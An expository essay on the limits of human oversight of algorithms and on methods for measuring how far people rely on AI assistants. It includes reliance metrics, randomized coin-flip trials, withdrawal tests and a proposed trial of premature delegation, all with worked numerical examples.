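Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 such policies and found two problems. People mostly can't provide the oversight the policies require, since they tend to miss an algorithm's errors and often override it when it is right. By presenting human oversight as a safeguard, the policies also make it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms, while shifting the blame for failures to front-line staff. Green recommends that an agency justify using an algorithm at all, and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, before the public reviews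 the plan.

Defenders of oversight rules can reply that poor oversight may still be better than none. A caseworker who misses most errors might still notice that the system has confused a claimant with someone else, and people can appeal to her. Without the rules, some agencies would automate the whole decision. The AI Act also requires more than a human presence, because it names automation bias and makes providers account for it in their designs.

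The reply justifies keeping a person involved, but it doesn't justify counting her as a safeguard without testing whether she is one. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno say she would need time, information, incentives and mental engagement to contest the system's output. An agency could plant some wrong recommendations and count how many its staff catch. If they catch one in seven, it should rely mainly on some other protection. A few decisions may call for limits on automation itself. The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Science Research—but Raise Ethical Red Flags* summarises an essay that suggests strict limits on automating research funding awards and approvals for publication.

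### Recording who settled what

A more modest remedy is to write down who settled each layer of a decision. The head teacher's record might look like this.

| Layer | Settled by | What she did |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as success | Head teacher | Before opening the assistant, wrote "more children reading at home, phonics results no worse" |
| Which schemes to compare | Both | Added the neighbouring school's scheme to the assistant's four |
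| Which evidence counts | Assistant | Read its list of sources and changed nothing |
| The scoring | Head teacher | Rejected equal weights after seeing which weights would change the winner |
| The final pick | Both | Accepted the assistant's recommendation |
| The order form | Assistant | Checked the price and quantity |

The third row is the most useful to the governors because it shows where nobody at the school exercised much judgment. A governor who knows that publishers' trials tend to favour the publishers' own schemes can object there. The record also protects the head teacher, who can use it to show which parts she decided and which she took on trust.

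It matters when a person records her reasons for a decision. *Everything but the Software* (2026), a case study of a software project, argues that a record of approval can't show that anyone weighed the alternatives independently. It proposes that the person record the alternatives and her own reasons before she accepts the agent's recommendation. KIberblick similarly advises noting which alternatives the agent suggested and which ones the person examined herself. Nobody seems to have tested whether such records change decisions, but reasons written beforehand can't be copies of the agent's arguments.

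An agent could fill in much of the table from the conversation, similar to how Anthropic used a classifier to attribute decisions in coding sessions. That would save time, but it would give the head teacher one more document to sign without reading. It seems better for her to write two or three lines herself about the higher-level decisions and leave out minor ones, such as the colour of the book boxes.

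Records like this should also cover the people who set the terms of the work. The trial's researchers advise organisations to choose which decisions need a person's own judgment and to allow time for it. If a manager gives a claims handler 40 seconds to review each of an assistant's recommendations, the manager has decided how much checking there will be, and the record should list that decision under the manager's name.

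## How reliance on assistants is measured

The head teacher's record covers one decision by one person. To find out whether people rely on assistants too much or too little, researchers need many decisions and some idea of what people would have done without the advice.

### Own answer, advice, final answer

The usual experiment asks each question twice. A person gives her own answer, sees the assistant's and then gives a final answer. Of the 22 studies that *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviewed, 20 used a design of this kind. For estimates such as hours of training, researchers can then calculate the weight on advice. For questions with a right answer, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two rates:

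- relative AI reliance, which is how often a person switches to the assistant's answer when she was wrong and it is right
- relative self-reliance, which is how often she keeps her own answer when she was right and it is wrong.

Suppose a person and an assistant initially disagree on 50 questions, and exactly one of them is right each time. She is initially wrong on 40 questions and switches to the assistant's answer on 30 of them, so her relative AI reliance is 30/40 = 0.75. She is initially right on the other 10 and keeps her answer on four, so her relative self-reliance is 4/10 = 0.40. Schemmer and colleagues leave out questions on which the two agree from the start, because her final answer to those doesn't show whether she relied on the assistant or on herself.

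A simpler measure is how often people end up agreeing with the assistant. This person followed it on 36 of the 50 disagreements, or 72 per cent. But other people could follow it just as often and do much better or worse.

| | Followed right advice (of 40) | Followed wrong advice (of 10) | Right in the end (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| This person | 30 | 6 | 34 |
| A better judge of the advice | 36 | 0 | 46 |
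| A worse judge of the advice | 26 | 10 | 26 |

Eight of the 22 studies in the review reported agreement rates, though none relied on them alone.

A single score for appropriate reliance can also mislead. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised the overall score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it 37.7 per cent of the time with explanations and 40.0 per cent without, a difference that could be due to chance. They seem to have followed the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, which raises the overall score if most of the advice is right. People can also become better at accepting good advice while becoming worse at rejecting bad advice. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples made people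 more likely to accept a correction than those without, but also more likely to give up a right answer.

### Following too often, or at the wrong times

Both rates depend on hindsight. Someone who follows wrong advice from a usually reliable assistant, with no sign that it is wrong, hasn't made an error of judgment. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and chooses between the person's answer and the assistant's. It divides the shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from following the assistant too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

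In the example, a decision-maker who could always tell who was right would follow the assistant 40 times and get all 50 answers right. The real person followed it 36 times, and the best possible score with 36 is 46. She therefore lost 50 − 46 = 4 answers by following the assistant too rarely. She got 34 right, so she lost another 46 − 34 = 12 by choosing the wrong cases in which to follow it.

By the usual definitions, she overrelied on six questions and underrelied on 10, but those counts don't show how she could improve. By the new measure, she followed the assistant slightly too rarely, but her main problem was telling good advice from bad. Following the assistant every time would have given her six more correct answers, while choosing better when to follow it, without following it more often, could have given her up to 12 more.

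Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the most that pairing a person with the assistant could add. She would have scored 40 by always following the assistant, so pairing could add at most 10 correct answers. Her reliance loss is 4/10 = 0.4 and her discrimination loss is 12/10 = 1.2. These total 1.6, and a total above 1 means that she did worse than the assistant would have done alone.

The ideal score is usually lower than 50, because nobody could have known who was right every time. Suppose the only clue is how sure the assistant sounds. It is right on 36 of the 38 disagreements where it sounds sure, and on four of the 12 where it doesn't. The best policy is to follow it only when it sounds sure, which gives 36 + 8 = 44 right answers. With real data, researchers must estimate the ideal score. Guo and colleagues calculated a high estimate that allows for perfect hindsight and a lower one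 that groups similar cases together, and reached the same conclusions with both.

They applied the method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from a law school admission test with an AI's help. The original researchers suspected that explanations had failed to help because they made people rely on the AI too much. People did follow the AI too often, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the lost performance came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from their answers. That experiment was therefore unlikely to find that a person and the AI together did better than the AI alone, however well people used its advice.

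The method requires a choice between two answers, so it doesn't suit cases where someone combines them or writes a third. It also requires an answer key.

### When there is no right answer

Without an answer key, researchers can still measure how far an assistant moves people. They assign its preference at random and calculate

(share choosing A when it favours A) − (share choosing A when it favours B).

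Randomly assigning the assistant's recommendation matters because people can agree with an assistant without being influenced by it. Suppose 90 per cent of analysts would choose method A anyway, and the assistant always recommends A. Even if they ignore it, they will agree with it 90 per cent of the time. If a coin flip determines which method the assistant recommends, analysts who ignore it will choose A 90 per cent of the time whichever method it recommends, so the measured effect is zero.

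When the coin is fair, the rate at which people agree with the assistant is 50 per cent plus half the effect in percentage points. The 86 per cent agreement and the 72-point effect that Herdagdelen and colleagues reported in the coin-flip trial are therefore the same result on two scales.

This method doesn't require people to give their own answer first, so it can capture what happens when they don't have one. But it doesn't show what they would have chosen without the assistant. Suppose 95 per cent choose A when the assistant favours A and 40 per cent when it favours B, an effect of 55 percentage points. If 90 per cent of a third group choose A with an assistant that expresses no preference, then arguing for B accounts for 50 of the 55 points.

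Both options have to be defensible, because otherwise researchers would be steering people towards a mistake, which is hard to justify with real patients or real money. The method also measures how much an assistant sways people when it has been told to take a side. To learn which way it leans in ordinary use, researchers have to run it without that instruction.

### Taking the assistant away

Withdrawal tests instead measure how well people work alone after a period of working with an assistant. The assistant's effect is simple to estimate if researchers also tested everyone beforehand. Suppose the average score falls from 80 to 70 among people who used an assistant, and from 80 to 76 among people who never had one, perhaps because the second test was harder. The estimated effect is the difference between the two falls, or 6 points.

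A second unaided test some weeks later helps to interpret that 6-point gap. If the gap has closed without retraining, the sudden change may only have disrupted people's performance temporarily. If it remains, they are more likely to have lost a skill or never learned it.

Long trials are harder to run because people don't stay in their groups. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports a trial that gave 400 randomly chosen social scientists two months of free access to Claude Code and followed them and a control group for six months. Of those with access, 42 per cent used AI for data analysis, but so did 35 per cent of the control group. When the free months ended, 31 per cent paid for access themselves, so many people kept using it.

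Comparing everyone by their original group is still fair, but it measures the effect of being offered an assistant rather than the effect of using one. If an offer raises use by 7 percentage points, and using the assistant lowers a person's unaided score by 10 points, the group's average falls by only 0.7 points, which a trial could easily miss. Researchers who want to study skill over several months would do better to recruit people who have little other access to AI, or to have everyone do some of their work under supervision without AI.

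### Classifying usage records

Usage records show what people do when no researcher has given them a task. They also cover far more people than an experiment can. Anthropic, for example, analysed 400,000 coding sessions. That is too many for people to read, so a model classifies them, and its mistakes matter most when the behaviour being measured is rare.

Suppose 100 of 100,000 conversations involve someone handing over a serious moral decision. A classifier catches 90 of them but also wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the others, about 500 conversations. The reported rate is then almost six times the true one, even though the classifier is right more than 99 per cent of the time.

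Researchers can correct for this if they know very precisely how often the classifier makes each kind of mistake. If it wrongly flagged 0.5 per cent of ordinary conversations but they thought the rate was 0.55, they would estimate 44 serious cases instead of 100. Sharma and colleagues checked 50 conversations by hand, which is useful for finding gross errors but far too few to measure error rates this precisely. It would help to have people read several hundred flagged conversations, with the users' permission, and a random sample of the rest.

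Even a perfect classifier is limited to the transcript, and a head teacher who accepts the assistant's table at once could leave the same transcript as one who spends a week reading the brochures before deciding. Researchers could ask a sample of users what they did next and whether they had made up their minds before they asked.

### How far experiments resemble ordinary use

The two-step design has a drawback for studying early delegation: it makes people form a view before they see the advice. Many wouldn't otherwise do this, and it can change how they use the advice. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which some people predicted whether defendants would be rearrested before seeing an AI's prediction, while others saw it from the start. Those who answered first had a lower reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, but a slightly higher discrimination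 loss. Since most studies in the field use this design, they may underestimate reliance loss in ordinary use.

Researchers can measure reliance by comparing people who see an assistant's advice with a separate group who answer alone. Suppose 60 per cent of people answer a question correctly alone, and 35 per cent of a similar group do so after seeing wrong advice. If wrong advice never leads anyone to the right answer, about 35/60, or 58 per cent, of those who would have been right alone still answered correctly. This is a group average, so it doesn't identify which people the advice misled.

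Experiments also contain more AI errors than most people meet in practice, because researchers need enough wrong advice to study. The AI that Schemmer and colleagues used to detect fake hotel reviews was 86 per cent accurate, but they selected reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. They didn't tell participants how accurate it was. When the advice came without explanations, people had a relative AI reliance of 0.30 and a relative self-reliance of 0.72. Their accuracy fell from 55.5 per cent before the advice to 53.9 per cent after it, so the AI seemed slightly harmful.

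If the AI had been wrong only 14 per cent of the time and people had behaved the same way, accuracy would have risen to about 65 per cent, assuming their mistakes were unrelated to the AI's. This would still be far below the 86 per cent that the AI achieved alone, so the main problem would be underreliance. People might also have trusted the AI more after seeing fewer errors. The two rates are more useful than the change in accuracy because readers can use them to recalculate the result for an assistant that makes fewer mistakes.

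The recalculation becomes less reliable as models improve, since a new model's errors may be harder to spot and its explanations more persuasive. A scripted AI doesn't go out of date in the same way, and researchers can set its accuracy exactly, as *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* did. But people can't question a script or ask it to try again, which is much of what they do with a real assistant.

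Most participants have little at stake. Those in the hotel-review experiment came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and earned an extra 12 cents for each right answer. In the review of 22 studies, 20 used lay people or online workers, and almost half gave them tasks unrelated to their expertise. This is a reasonable way to study how people use an assistant on an unfamiliar subject, but a poor guide to how a radiologist treats a real patient's scan. Studies of experts tend to be small because experts are expensive and hard to recruit. Findings are more convincing when both kinds of study support them.

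Asking people how much they rely on an assistant isn't a good substitute for observing them. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied on an AI more followed its advice more often (r = 0.425), but their answers accounted for only 18 per cent of the variation in how often they followed it. In the experiment on contaminated water by Zhi and colleagues, people's performance varied with when they had the chatbot, but their ratings of their own critical thinking hardly did.

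Researchers can get closer to people's reasoning by having them think aloud as they work, as the 20 professionals in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* did. This relies less on memory, but explaining each step may make people more careful. Self-reports are still needed for some questions, such as whether people are glad they delegated a decision.

### Simulated users

Some researchers use a model to play the user, which is much cheaper than recruiting people. This works well for testing whether an agent asks for missing information. Runs with AI analysts can also show which choices matter before a human trial begins. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) tested a hypothesis on each of three datasets, using AI analysts with different models and instructions. The analysts' choices of method often reversed the conclusion about whether the data supported the hypothesis. Someone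 planning another coin-flip trial could use such runs to find decisions where the assistant's preference would change the recommendation.

Simulated users can't show how far a person would follow that preference. A simulated head teacher doesn't get tired, answer to governors or lose a skill through lack of practice. If the same model plays both the user and the assistant, the two may agree because they share its preferences. Researchers could compare simulated and real users on the same task, but a close match on film trivia would be weak evidence that they also match on decisions such as whether to leave a job.

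### A test for premature delegation

Whether delegation is premature depends on what a person knows when she delegates, and no single one of these methods measures that. A trial could combine them. For example, researchers could recruit school staff who choose teaching materials several times a year and randomly assign each person to one of three assistants. The first recommends something immediately, the second asks what the materials are for before recommending anything, and the third waits until the user has written down her criteria and a provisional choice.

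For each higher-level decision, such as how to weigh test results against ease of teaching, a coin flip would determine which of two defensible answers the assistant favours. The researchers would record who first proposed an answer at each level, whether anyone raised an alternative and who made the final choice. Because chance sets the assistant's preferences, the researchers could measure how much it influenced each level, including choices the staff later described as their own.

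Researchers running the trial would also have to check the three conditions for sound delegation. Just before a participant accepts a recommendation, they could ask her what the purchase is for and what grounds she has to trust the assistant on it. They could also give her two recommendations, one with a serious flaw, and see whether she can tell which is worse or knows how to find out. But these questions might prompt the thinking that the trial is meant to observe. By asking only a random half of the participants, researchers could measure how much the questions change people's choices.

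If answering early causes premature delegation, people who get an immediate answer should be more likely to accept a recommendation without meeting the conditions. The assistant's random preferences should also influence the criteria more in that group. If timing affects neither outcome, delaying the answer is probably not worthwhile. Some people will delegate at once and meet all three conditions, and the trial should count them as early but not premature.

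Following people for a year would show whether the effects last. They could make a purchase without the assistant at the start, after six months and at the end, alongside a group that never had the assistant. Researchers could also ask them to explain an earlier choice and say whether it still suits the school after its intake has changed.

Such a trial would need to be larger than the coin-flip trial. Suppose people follow the assistant on 86 per cent of choices when it answers first and 76 per cent when it waits. Researchers would need about 240 choices in each group, or 60 people making four choices each, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. They would need more people if some tend to follow the assistant on everything.
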